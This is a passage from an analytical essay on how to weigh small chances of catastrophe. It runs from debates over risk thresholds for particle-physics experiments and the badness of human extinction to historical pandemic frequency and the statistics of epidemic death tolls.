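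De Rújula might also have meant that a risk of 1 in 50 million is too small for any one person to care about. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding that risk is worth 20 cents per person. But for 6 billion people that comes to $1.2 billion, which is large enough to weigh against the benefits of an experiment, so multiplying the risk by the population is not absurd. The comparison with 120 certain deaths is harder to defend, because governments do approve roads and dams that they expect to kill people when the benefits are large enough. Kent agrees that benefits count, and even that an experiment might lead to a discovery that saves many lives. But he argues that someone who relies on the benefits is no longer claiming that the risk is negligible.

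Kent also looks for a consistent standard. British rules on nuclear waste limit the chance of some accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people to one in a million per year. Allowing the same expected number of deaths from a disaster that kills everyone gives a limit of about one in a million billion per year. No safety argument is likely to meet that limit. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument was flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below one in a trillion. The policy would therefore probably prove impossible to apply consistently. Kent responds to the objection that such limits are "impossibly Utopian" by saying that physicists could often reduce a particular risk much further than they do. He adds that people should reconsider the policy if it couldn't be applied consistently.

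Some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a more lenient standard, under which a new extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from asteroids, roughly one in a billion per year. Kent is unconvinced, because an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by pointing out that far more die of natural causes. Even by the asteroid standard, a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction in a year is a million times too high.

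### A billion pills

Some people will not accept any chance of a terrible outcome, however small. In 1998 and again in 2009, Olivier Chanel asked people whether they would swallow one pill from a billion identical pills for $220,000, knowing that one of the billion was deadly. About half of the 1998 subjects refused, according to *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks* (Blasco and Chichilnisky, 2018).

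If the subjects were weighing only average gains and losses in dollars, those who refused must have valued their own lives at more than $220 trillion. Economists' usual estimates at the time were between $1.7 million and $7 million. Blasco and Chichilnisky show that ordinary risk aversion can explain many of the refusals without such a high value, and without making people unreasonably cautious about small bets. In one version of this explanation, people would value a coin toss that pays either $100 or $200 at $149.98, just under its average of $150.

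But some subjects said they would refuse no matter how many pills were in the pile. Expected utility theory ranks choices by how good their outcomes are on average for the person choosing. It cannot explain these refusals if death is only finitely bad, because as the pile grows, the chance of dying shrinks towards zero and the offer becomes almost the same as a free $220,000.

Blasco and Chichilnisky therefore use a score with two parts, based on Chichilnisky's earlier work. One part is the ordinary expected value. The other counts only the catastrophe, however unlikely it is. If L is the value of the subject's life, r the reward, p the chance of dying and λ the weight on the ordinary part, the score for taking a pill is

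λ × [p × r + (1 − p) × (L + r)] + (1 − λ) × r.

The subject accepts if this is more than L. If L is $3 million and r is $220,000, someone who puts more than about 7% of the weight on the catastrophe will refuse at any odds.

This describes the refusals well, but it would be a bad rule for decisions about extinction. The part of the rule that counts only the catastrophe is the same whether the probability is 1 in 10 or one in a trillion trillion, and almost anything people do could conceivably end in disaster. The subjects probably don't live by it. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley, 2024) cites about 41,000 road deaths a year in the United States. At that rate, the average American runs a one in a billion risk of dying on the road about every four minutes. Someone who refuses the pill and then drives to the shops may have refused because they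 dislike the idea of choosing to swallow poison, or because they don't trust the person who counted the pills. The experiment shows that many people depart from expected value when the chance of death is tiny, but not that they are right to do so.

### Everyone, or almost everyone

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. With today's population of about 8 billion, the war that kills 99% would cause about 7.92 billion deaths. Killing everyone would add only 80 million, but Parfit thought those last deaths would make by far the greater difference, because they would also prevent all future generations from existing.

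*Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew, 2022) compares a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. The Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. If 10 billion people live on it for that long, peace would lead to 10 billion billion years of human life. After a war that kills 99%, the survivors might take a thousand years to rebuild the population, and just under 8,000 billion years of life would be lost. A war that kills everyone would add a further loss of more than 9 billion billion years, over a million times the loss from the first war.

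Kent does a similar calculation in lives. If ten billion people are alive at any time and each lives a hundred years, 10^17 people will live over a billion years. On this estimate, extinction is about ten million times as bad as the deaths of the ten billion people alive when it happens. He regards the figure as crude and controversial.

Many people don't share Parfit's view until someone draws their attention to the future. Shulman and Thornley describe a 2019 survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber in which only 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The figure rose to 50% among people prompted to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% among those asked to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. People may have overlooked something important until they were prompted, or they may have answered the question the researchers had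 steered them towards.

The main objection is that people who never exist cannot miss anything. Someone who takes this view can agree that 80 million more deaths are terrible while denying that the missing generations make the loss any worse. On this view, the first 7.92 billion deaths are 99 times as bad as the last 80 million, instead of less than a millionth as bad. Kent takes the objection seriously and asks whether the loss of future lives harms the people who never come into existence or those alive now, who lose their descendants. He thinks it harms both, but concedes that each answer has difficulties.

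Ignoring everyone whose existence depends on our choices has difficulties too. Parfit pointed out that large policies affect which people meet and have children, and so who is born. If a government uses up the soil and people go hungry two centuries later, most of those people would never have existed under a more careful government. As long as their lives are worth living, the policy has made none of them worse off, yet it still seems wrong. A common compromise is to care about how well future people live, but not about whether there are any. People who accept this may still mind extinction for other reasons, such as the end of science and art, or the wishes of earlier generations who worked for a future they would not see.

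Philosophers have not settled this dispute, but premise 4 doesn't depend on the answer. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone now alive means 8 million expected deaths, whether or not the unborn count. The dispute matters more when the probability is much smaller. At one in a billion, the expected loss is eight lives if only people now alive count, and 100 million if Kent's future generations count in full.

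### What governments would pay for people now alive

Shulman and Thornley think that arguments from future generations would justify policies that voters in a democracy would reject. If preventing extinction matters overwhelmingly, a government should cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies whose residents stay permanently cut off from the world. Shulman and Thornley argue instead that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which American regulators already use for road safety and pollution, justifies spending far more to guard against catastrophes than governments do now.

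The method uses the *value of a statistical life*. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The United States has about 340 million people. Removing a 0.1% chance that all of them die is therefore worth

0.001 × 340 million × $10 million = $3.4 trillion.

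Shulman and Thornley make a more cautious calculation. They consider nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people, out of a world population of at most 9 billion, so an American's chance of dying in one is at least 5 in 9. They use a US population of 330 million and value each life saved at $7 million, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range. Cutting the chance of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is then worth $1.27 trillion. Regulators discount later benefits, and at the high rate of 7% a year, the same benefit arriving after ten years is worth $646 billion today. Shulman and Thornley estimate that a package of measures with this effect would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive.

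The doubtful number is the 0.1-point reduction in risk. To defend it, they ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that match what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They think 5 in 1,000 is a better estimate, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. But if the reduction were below about 0.06 points, the cautious version would fail. They also start from a much higher risk than the argument for concern does. Using estimates by Toby Ord, they put the chance of a catastrophe at about 1.85% per decade, so the package has to remove only about a twentieth of the risk. If the total risk were 0.1% per decade, the package would have to remove more than 60% of it to be worth $400 billion.

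Another objection is that the value of a statistical life comes from small risks to individuals, often around 1 in 10,000. Few people would accept certain death for $10 million, and most couldn't pay that much to avoid it. Applying the value to large risks gives impossible figures. At $10 million per life, removing a 50% chance that everyone in the United States dies would be worth $1,700 trillion, more than fifty times what the country produces in a year.

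The objection is less serious for the measures that Shulman and Thornley propose. Their package would cut each American's risk of dying by about 1 in 1,800, at a cost of about $1,200 each. That reduction is only five or six times larger than the risks economists study. But an important limit of the method is that it relies on risks to one person at a time. A worker who accepts higher pay for a dangerous job knows that if he dies, his children will probably live on and inherit his earnings. We therefore learn little from his choice about how much he would pay to save them as well. Most people have a reason to pay more to prevent a catastrophe because it threatens everyone together.

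These figures justify preventing mass death, whether or not anyone survives. The extra badness of extinction matters most for projects like refuges, where a small group could outlast a catastrophe and rebuild. A refuge would save very few people now alive, so it does badly in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should spend as much on refuges as citizens are willing to pay on moral grounds. At $5 per American, that would be $1.65 billion a year.

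### Never risk ruin

Some writers reject this kind of weighing when everything is at stake. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that if an action might severely harm public health or the environment worldwide, nobody should take it unless its proponents can show with near-certainty that it is safe. To avoid what they call paranoia and paralysis, Taleb and colleagues limit the rule to "ruin" problems, in which a whole system could fail beyond recovery. They apply it to genetically modified crops, which they consider a global danger, but not to nuclear energy, whose harm they consider more limited and better understood.

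Any risk of ruin will eventually come close to certainty, according to the reasoning that Daily Maverick (2019) reports in a critical column. Someone who plays ten rounds of Russian roulette has only a 16% chance of surviving. Similarly, a 0.1% annual risk of extinction becomes a 99.3% risk over 5,000 years. A gambler who can lose everything cannot rely on a good average, because he has to stop playing the first time he loses.

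A constant yearly risk of ruin makes ruin almost certain eventually, but ruin is not inevitable if the risk shrinks fast enough to keep the total small. If the risk starts at 0.1% and falls by 1% of its value every year, the total over all future time is about 9.5%, the same as for a century at a constant 0.1%. If it halves every year, the total is about 0.2%. New technologies often become safer as people learn to use them, but nobody can learn from an accident that causes extinction.

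The argument also does not apply directly to a risk that people take only once. The risk that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere, for example, existed only on that day. Taleb and colleagues might reply that a society that accepts one such risk will accept others, and that a hundred separate 0.1% risks also add up to about a 9.5% chance of ruin. That is a good reason to judge the policy as a whole and keep a running total, but not to refuse every risk of ruin, because a small enough total may be worth accepting. The NESS's *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014) similarly calls the argument mathematically rigorous but "too absolute".

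Refusing an action can be dangerous too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that strong versions of the precautionary principle are paralysing, because they forbid precautions as well as the things those precautions are meant to stop. A ban on modified crops might leave farmers without a variety that could survive a new plant disease. A spacecraft that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. When both options carry some risk of ruin, a rule that forbids any such risk cannot be used to choose between them.

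Sunstein's narrower principle for catastrophic harm is that governments should take special care over worst cases even when nobody can estimate their probability well. He argues for it partly because people often underestimate the expected loss, and because politicians put off precautions whose benefits come long after the costs. But officials still have to consider a precaution's cost and the new dangers it would create. This makes his principle much closer to the cost-loss rule than to a ban on risking ruin. It is also less decisive, since two officials who accept it can disagree about which worst case deserves special care.

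### Can caution count against survival?

Pettigrew argues that someone who is especially worried about bad outcomes should not always be especially keen to prevent extinction, because the long future that Parfit wanted to protect might turn out to be terrible.

He uses a theory of choice that the philosopher Lara Buchak developed. His example is Sheila, a birdwatcher who values every new species equally. She can visit a nature reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Under expected utility theory she should choose the second, where the average is 50, but it seems rational to prefer a certain 49. Buchak's theory allows this by letting people give extra weight to worse outcomes. For example, Sheila might replace a probability p of getting a better outcome with p^1.5. Her 50% chance of 100 species then counts as about 35%,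 so the second reserve is worth only about 35 species to her.

Pettigrew applies the theory to four possible futures. The unit of value is one year of extremely happy human life.

| Future | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in 1 million | 10^19 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | Almost all the rest | 10^13 |
| Extinction within a century | 1 in 1,000 | 10^6 |
| Long and miserable | 1 in 1 billion | −10^19 |

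Pettigrew supposes that a donation to prevent extinction slightly raises the chance of a long happy future, and raises the chance of a long miserable one by a third as much. Expected utility theory therefore favours the donation. Under the risk weighting p^1.5, a 1 in a million chance of the happy future counts as only 1 in a billion, while a 1 in a billion chance of misery counts as 1.5 in a billion. The weighting also shrinks small increases in the chance of happiness and enlarges small increases in the chance of misery, so the donation now looks harmful. Pettigrew calculates that a somewhat risk-averse donor should prefer to support a peaceful, painless end to humanity.

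He argues that this may apply even to people who like taking risks. He thinks a climber leading a roped group should turn back if some members would rather do so than risk serious injury, even if most would go on. So people whose choices could harm others should give extra weight to the wishes of the more cautious, and future generations will probably include many cautious people.

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) reply that the climber should turn back because she has no right to expose the others to serious harm without their consent. This explanation needs no special rule about cautious people. It also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient, even if she doesn't know how cautious he is.

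They add that our choices can affect how cautious future people will be. In one example, a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties, who will face a gamble between great happiness and great unhappiness and will grow up to hate risk. Or she can have a different child in her thirties, who will certainly have a satisfactory life but will grow up to love risk. The first child's attitude would favour having waited, while the second's would favour having taken the gamble. Whichever she chooses, the rule implies that she should have done the opposite, so it cannot guide her.

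In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2022) finds a related problem even with a fixed population. Two people each have 5 units of welfare, and a coin toss would give one of them 11 and the other nothing. The total is certain to rise from 10 to 11, so someone who cares only about the total should toss the coin. But if both people are risk averse and square the probability of winning, each values the toss at only 2.75 and would rather keep 5. Respecting their attitudes therefore conflicts with maximizing the total, which Pettigrew's argument assumes we should do. Mogensen adds that nobody has found an acceptable way to combine people's risk attitudes when it is still open who will exist.

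These replies weaken the claim that everyone should choose cautiously, but a risk-averse donor could still accept the first argument. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's best answer is that if she fears a long miserable future, she can work against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. However cautious she is, replacing some chance of a miserable future with a chance of a good one is better than replacing it with a chance of extinction. Attempts to hasten extinction would also probably involve violence, and could make a miserable future more likely if people survived them. No one could bring about the peaceful, painless extinction that Pettigrew describes.

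The result also depends on probabilities that Pettigrew calls very speculative, and on there being a possible future as bad as the best one is good. He considers whether art, science and other achievements might add enough value to the happy future to reverse the result, but finds this a little ad hoc. In his later paper, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, he expects many readers to treat the conclusion as proof that one of the assumptions is false, and he remains agnostic.

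His argument, like Parfit's, depends on the future being enormous. Without that future, the sum no longer includes the 10^19 years of happiness or the 10^19 years of misery, only the danger to the 8 billion people alive now. For them, a catastrophe that kills everyone is close to the worst possible outcome, so giving extra weight to bad outcomes makes preventing it more important.

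## What pandemics show

Unlike the queen's volcano, which is fictional, pandemics have a historical record. They are rare enough that people who dismiss warnings about them are usually right, but enough have happened that we can estimate how often those people are wrong and how many people die when they are.

### Two rules about outbreaks

Someone who predicts that each outbreak of an unfamiliar disease will not become a pandemic will be right far more often than a hospital manager who budgets each year on the assumption that there will be no pandemic. This is because a year contains many outbreaks.

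Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, collected records of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945 and calculated each one's intensity, which is the number of deaths per year divided by the world's population. In 244 of them, the intensity was known or presumed to be below a level that would now mean about 8,000 deaths a year. On the curve they fitted to the data, about 1 epidemic in 40 is as intense as COVID-19 was, and about 1 in 300 is as intense as the flu of 1918. The records include only epidemics big enough for historians to notice. Most outbreaks end after a few cases, so the first rule could easily be right 999 times in 1,000.

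The second rule has a worse record. According to *Global health 2050*, a report on how to reduce early deaths, there were at least four influenza pandemics and two global coronavirus outbreaks between the flu of 1918 and COVID-19. Even without those two outbreaks, a pandemic began in about six of the 103 years from 1918 to 2020, so "no pandemic this year" was right about 94% of the time. "No pandemic as bad as COVID-19 this year" was right 98% of the time. It failed only twice, which is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the yearly chance of such a pandemic could be anywhere between about 0.2% and 7%.

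People can go wrong by treating a good record of dismissing individual outbreaks as a reason to dismiss the risk of any pandemic. If health officials hear of 30 outbreaks a year, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a pandemic, the chance of a pandemic that year is about 3%. An official who is rightly 99.9% confident that each outbreak won't become a pandemic should still expect one about once every 33 years.

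### The yearly chance and the expected loss

Marani and colleagues estimated that an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 should occur about once every 59 years, which is a chance of 1.7% a year. News reports rounded this to 2%. Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought* added that someone born in 2000 would have had about a 38% chance of experiencing such a pandemic by 2021. The paper calculates the 38% differently. It assumes that without lockdowns and other measures COVID-19 might have killed eight times as many people, estimates that an epidemic of that intensity occurs once every 209 years, and works out the chance of at least one in a lifetime of 100 years:

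1 − (1 − 1/209)^100 ≈ 0.38.

All of these figures are too high. The journal's *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023), as quoted in *What are the odds of dying in the next pandemic?* on Likelier, a website that compares everyday risks, says the computer code counted the epidemics of two successive years as one year's total. This roughly doubled the number of epidemics and the estimated chance of a rare, severe one in any year. Halving the published yearly chance gives about 0.85% for an epidemic like COVID-19, or once in about 120 years, and reduces the 38% to about 21%. Likelier's reading of the correction gives a similar 0.75% to 1% a year.

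Other methods give higher figures. Researchers working with the Center for Global Development, a think tank, simulated hundreds of thousands of epidemics. They estimate an even chance of another pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 within 25 years, or about 2.7% a year.

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic. The table multiplies that number by each estimate of the yearly chance.

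| Estimate | Chance per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Marani and colleagues, halved after the correction | 0.85% | about 130,000 |
| Marani and colleagues, as first published | 1.7% | about 250,000 |
| Center for Global Development | 2.7% | about 400,000 |

These totals are based on every severe pandemic killing the same number of people as COVID-19, but some would kill far more. When the Center for Global Development's researchers averaged over all their simulated epidemics, they got about 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory diseases, six times the highest figure in the table. This average seems too high to many people because a typical year has far fewer deaths.

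Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017), in *Pandemic risk*, had earlier estimated the loss from pandemic influenza alone. They used past pandemics and insurers' models to estimate how likely each level of severity was, then valued the lives lost as well as the income. They expected an average of 720,000 deaths and a total loss of about $500 billion a year, or 0.6% of global income. Studies that counted only income had put the loss at about $80 billion. The burden would fall mainly on poorer countries, with losses of 1.6% of national income in lower-middle-income countries and 0.3% in rich ones.

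On these figures, a $10 billion yearly programme would pay for itself if it reduced the expected loss by 2%. Fan and colleagues call their estimates relatively crude and acknowledge that putting a price on a small risk of death is controversial. But even if the true expected loss were a fifth of their estimate, the programme would pay for itself by reducing that loss by 10%.

By one estimate, severe pandemics like that of 1918 would cause about 95% of expected deaths, and moderate ones about 5%. A government that prepared only for moderate pandemics because they are more likely would therefore ignore nearly all of the danger.

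### Why the average misleads

Deaths from epidemics have a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme values are common enough, and large enough, to dominate the total. Wealth also has a heavy tail, so if the richest person in the world joins a crowd of a thousand, the average wealth may rise to hundreds of millions of dollars. Height does not, and the average height hardly changes if the tallest person joins.

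In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) studied 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The median death toll was 76,000, but the mean was 4.9 million. By their figures, the Black Death killed 137.5 million people, 39% of the total for all 72, and the four worst epidemics together account for 82%. Without the Black Death, the mean would be 3 million. A historian writing in 1330 could not have known that the mean was about to rise.

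They describe the tail with a parameter, ξ. For very large epidemics, the chance of more than x deaths is roughly proportional to x^(−1/ξ). They estimate ξ at 1.62. Multiplying the number of deaths by ten therefore multiplies the chance by

10^(−1/1.62) ≈ 0.24.

An epidemic that kills ten times as many people is only about a quarter as likely, so each tenfold step up in size adds more to the expected number of deaths than the step before.

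When ξ is above 1, the mean is infinite. However many epidemics someone averages, a bigger one will eventually raise the average sharply. Real epidemics cannot behave like this, because no disease can kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretched the scale of death tolls so that the world's population of 7.7 billion became infinity, fitted the curve on that scale, and converted the answer back. This gave a finite mean of about 7 million deaths, more than 40% above the simple average of past events.

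In "Tail risk of contagious diseases", Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb checked whether errors in old records could explain their result. In 10,000 trials they changed every death toll at random by up to 20%, and in another 10,000 they removed between one and seven epidemics. The estimate of ξ, which measures how heavy the tail of the death-toll distribution is, stayed above 1, so the fitted distribution still had no finite mean.

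Cirillo and Taleb conclude that it makes no sense to compare deaths from a pandemic with deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders. About as many people will die falling off ladders next year as this year, because one fall doesn't cause another. But an infected person can infect several others, so a disease that has killed a few dozen people this month may kill a million next year. Dutch engineers build dykes to withstand the highest sea level they can reasonably expect, not the average one, and Cirillo and Taleb want governments to plan for epidemics the same way.

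In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020), the physicist Álvaro Corral reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found the evidence inconclusive. Most of the data came from a Wikipedia list that includes only one epidemic between 737 and 1485, the Black Death. Smaller epidemics must have happened during those seven centuries but are missing from the list. Removing a few more events at random, as Cirillo and Taleb did, cannot correct for these missing epidemics.

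Corral also showed that the log-normal curve fits at least as well. It too has a heavy tail, but its mean is finite. When he generated artificial epidemics from this curve, he could not tell their statistics apart from those of the real ones. In his shorter *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), he found that the curve Cirillo and Taleb favour fits comparably well only for the 21 largest epidemics, with more than about 350,000 deaths each.

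This is a sound criticism of the claim that the mean is infinite, but it does little to make pandemics less worrying. Corral's fitted log-normal curve has a mean of about 26 million deaths per epidemic. Capping the toll of any one epidemic at 7.7 billion lowers the mean to about 14 million, which is still twice Cirillo and Taleb's figure. On either account, the average death toll of past epidemics probably underestimates the true mean by an unknown amount.

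### January to April 2020

On 24 January 2020, Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*, warned on Twitter that the media were overreacting to the outbreak in Wuhan. He wrote that, from what was known, the virus spread moderately well and was not especially deadly. UnHerd reports that the British government later cited this message to defend its slow response, and that Horton accused the government of rewriting history.

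Two days after Horton's message, Joseph Norman, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Nassim Taleb published a short note, *Systemic Risk of Pandemic via Novel Pathogens*. They argued that air travel allowed a new disease to spread much further than in the past, and that early estimates of how fast it was spreading would probably be too low. They wanted governments to restrict travel at once, while little was known about the virus, because the restrictions would do less good later.

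Much of the press was more relaxed, as examples collected by Slate Star Codex show. Vox asked in a tweet whether this would be a deadly pandemic and answered "No." The *Daily Beast* complained that the virus was dominating headlines when it had killed no Americans and the flu was "the real threat". In February the *Washington Post* warned against an aggressive government response because it might lead people to blame minorities.

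Forecasters did not expect a disaster either. On 20 February the psychologist Philip Tetlock's "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, put the chance of at least 200,000 cases within a month at 3%. The world passed 200,000 cases within that month. The American stock market had reached a record high eight days before the forecast.

Some scholars of risk were more worried about panic. On 28 February 2020, Cass Sunstein wrote in a Bloomberg column that many people were more frightened than they had reason to be. He blamed "probability neglect", the tendency to think about how bad an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is. On 12 March, the day after the WHO called Covid-19 a pandemic, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued in *Why What Does Not Kill Us Makes Us Panic* that people fear events that kill many at once far more than equally deadly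 events spread over time. He gave the example of the swine flu of 2009.

Sunstein was right that the typical American had little chance of catching the virus that week, but the case for preparing depended on what might happen to everybody in the following months. By late March he had written another column, which used cost-benefit analysis to support strict measures.

In an essay of April 2020, Scott Alexander criticizes journalists for treating "probably not" as if it meant "no" when they covered the risk of a pandemic. He does not blame them for failing to predict it, which he thinks was hard. He gives himself a B-minus, since he had begun to stock up in mid-February but never announced that a disaster was coming. He would ask any journalist who had merely repeated the experts' reassurances how confident the experts were. Wuhan was already locked down, so he doubts that anyone could have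 put the chance of a global disaster below 10%. If it was 10%, he argues, the headline should have been that there was a 10% chance of a pandemic that would kill hundreds of thousands of people and keep everyone else at home for months.

He compares this with a survey he ran about cryonics, which means freezing people's bodies after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Regular users of a forum on probability, many of whom had signed up to be frozen, gave cryonics a 12% chance of working. People with no interest in it gave it 15%. The two groups gave similar odds but disagreed about how to act on them. He suspects that the same was true in February 2020, and that the people who prepared early had no better forecasts than anyone else.

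Kelsey Piper's article for Vox on 6 February is his best example. She wrote that the outbreak probably would not become a nightmare pandemic but still might, and that nobody should tell the public there was nothing to worry about. Her advice was good even though the outcome she thought less likely is the one that happened.

The weak point in Alexander's case is the 10%. He chose it in April, when he knew what had happened, while in February the forecasters he admires had given a 3% chance to a milder-sounding event. Even at 3%, though, "worry about the flu instead" was poor advice. A 3% chance of 15 million deaths is an expected loss of 450,000 lives, which is within the WHO's estimate of 290,000 to 650,000 deaths a year from seasonal flu.

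Under the cost-loss rule, whether 3% justified a response depends on the response's cost and how much harm it would avert. Suppose a pandemic would do $20 trillion of harm. Spending $20 billion on masks, tests and hospital equipment would be worthwhile at any probability above 1% if it averted a tenth of that harm. Closing schools and offices for two months, at a cost of $2 trillion, would be worthwhile only above 20% if it averted half. With these numbers, 3% was enough to justify preparation in February, but even Alexander's 10% would not have justified a long shutdown. The threshold for a travel restriction or a ban on large gatherings would fall somewhere in between.

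Hindsight can also mislead us about who was good at spotting the danger. UnHerd's journalist, who had written in January that the virus would not be the next Black Death, admires the bloggers and technology investors who prepared early, but admits he may be picking out the people who turned out to be right. Norman and his colleagues would have given much the same warning about any new, fast-spreading virus. Their advice may have been good, but always recommending precaution shows no more skill at spotting the dangerous virus than always recommending calm.

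Six outbreaks caused alarm between 2000 and the arrival of COVID-19: SARS, bird flu, swine flu, MERS, Ebola and Zika. One disaster in seven scares is roughly what someone who gave each a 10% chance of disaster should expect, but the list is short and was drawn up afterwards, so it is also consistent with many other probabilities.

Even in the middle of the crisis, experts found the numbers hard to predict. On 16 and 17 March, researchers at the University of Massachusetts asked 18 specialists how many confirmed cases the United States would have by 29 March. Their average guess was 20,000, and the actual number was 122,653. Only three gave a range that included a number that high. A journalist at UnHerd adds that people who thought there was a 10% chance of disaster had reason to keep quiet, because nine times out of ten they would look foolish.

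### Two swine flus

The United States had made the opposite mistake in 1976, when it set out to vaccinate everyone against a swine flu that never spread beyond one army base. The warnings grew more certain as they moved up the government. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who wrote a history of the affair for a later health secretary, found that the scientists had considered a pandemic possible rather than likely. Some privately put the chance as low as 2%, but nobody had asked them for a number. David Mathews, the health secretary at the time, told the White House budget office that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year.

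The vaccine slightly raised the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Later studies estimated about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 among the 40 million who received it. Most patients recovered, but a few dozen died.

A 2% chance of a pandemic could still have justified vaccination. If a pandemic would have killed 500,000 Americans and the vaccine would have saved half of them, the programme would have prevented 5,000 deaths on average, far more than it caused. But the government could have made the vaccine, stored it, and waited for a second outbreak before giving it to anyone. Albert Sabin, who developed the oral polio vaccine, came to favour this plan. Others feared that flu would spread across the country faster than nurses could vaccinate people. Whether it was better to wait depended on how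 much warning a second outbreak would give, but officials decided to make the vaccine and to use it at the same time, before they knew.

In 2009 another swine flu did cause a pandemic, which the WHO declared in June. It was much milder than health officials had feared. France had ordered 94 million doses of vaccine for about 65 million people and used only a small part of them. The following year a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused the WHO of wasting public money and spreading unjustified fear, and criticised it for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret. The *BMJ*, a medical journal, reported that some experts who had written the WHO's earlier guidance on pandemics had received money from companies that made flu drugs.

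An independent review chaired by Fineberg found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions, but it faulted the organization for defining a pandemic by how widely a disease had spread, regardless of its severity. People who heard the word "pandemic" in 2009 might reasonably have expected something like the 1918 flu.

The critics also used too low a figure for deaths from the 2009 swine flu. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500, but the table in Cirillo and Taleb's paper gives a range of 152,000 to 575,000, which makes the alarm look exaggerated rather than absurd. The episode may have made some people slower to react in 2020, because they remembered a recent pandemic that most families had hardly noticed.

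### Bird flu

H5N1, a strain of bird flu, is a current test of both rules. It first infected people in Hong Kong in 1997, when it killed six of the 18 known patients. By August 2025 the WHO had counted 990 human infections since 2003, nearly half of them (475) fatal. The true death rate is probably lower, because doctors test the sickest patients most often and miss many mild cases. Most of the patients had caught the virus from birds or other animals, and it had not begun to spread steadily from person to person. Likelier's entry, reviewed in May 2026, still lists it among the candidates for the next pandemic because it has also spread among dairy cattle in the United States.

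Someone who said every year from 1997 to 2025 that H5N1 would not cause a pandemic was right 29 times in a row. By the rule of three, that record rules out only a yearly chance of a pandemic above about 10%. The years before 2024 are also a doubtful guide to the current risk, because the virus was not yet spreading among American cows, which come into close contact with farm workers.

Testing milk, giving farm workers protective equipment and keeping a stock of vaccine that matches the virus cost far less than a pandemic, and most of them would be worth doing even if the yearly chance of one were well below 1%. Vaccinating the whole population now would need much stronger evidence, as the experience of 1976 suggests.

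### Could a pandemic kill everyone?

The record of pandemics supports part of the argument for concern. A rule that is right in 98 years out of 100 can still be a bad basis for policy if tens of millions of people die in the other two. But pandemics are an easier case than extinction, because they happen often enough to estimate their frequency and they leave survivors who can learn from them. After an outbreak of MERS in 2015, for example, South Korea changed its laws to allow faster approval of tests, and it was testing people on a large scale within weeks of its first cases of COVID-19.

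Applying the 2% figure to other dangers would also be a mistake. The frequency of past pandemics is no evidence about the frequency of AI disasters, for example. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they were comparing how seriously people should take these risks.

Researchers also disagree about whether a pandemic could itself cause extinction. Cirillo and Taleb describe pandemics as a potentially existential risk. In a conference abstract written before the correction, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) estimated that if a vaccine took a year to arrive, a pandemic killing most of the world's population should happen at least once every 12,000 years. Their records contain no pandemic of that size, so the estimate comes from extending a curve far beyond the events used to draw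 it.

Corral's results show how little we can establish by extending a curve beyond the recorded death tolls. He fitted two curves to the same 72 epidemics, and both describe the past acceptably. Extended to 7.7 billion deaths, one gives about a 1 in 120 chance that an epidemic on the scale of those 72 would kill everybody, and the other gives about 1 in 2,700. Neither figure is credible, because the curves leave out things that stop a disease before it reaches everyone, such as immunity, distance and quarantine.

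The worst pandemics on record fell well short of extinction. By Cirillo and Taleb's figures, the Black Death killed about 35% of the world's population, but over more than 20 years. The forum post *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* calculates that the deadliest single year was 1520, when epidemics, mainly in the Americas, killed 10.3% of humanity. It also finds that the share of people who die in epidemics each year has tended to fall over the centuries, although the year explains less than 40% of the variation. The trend might continue because of modern medicine or reverse because of air travel.

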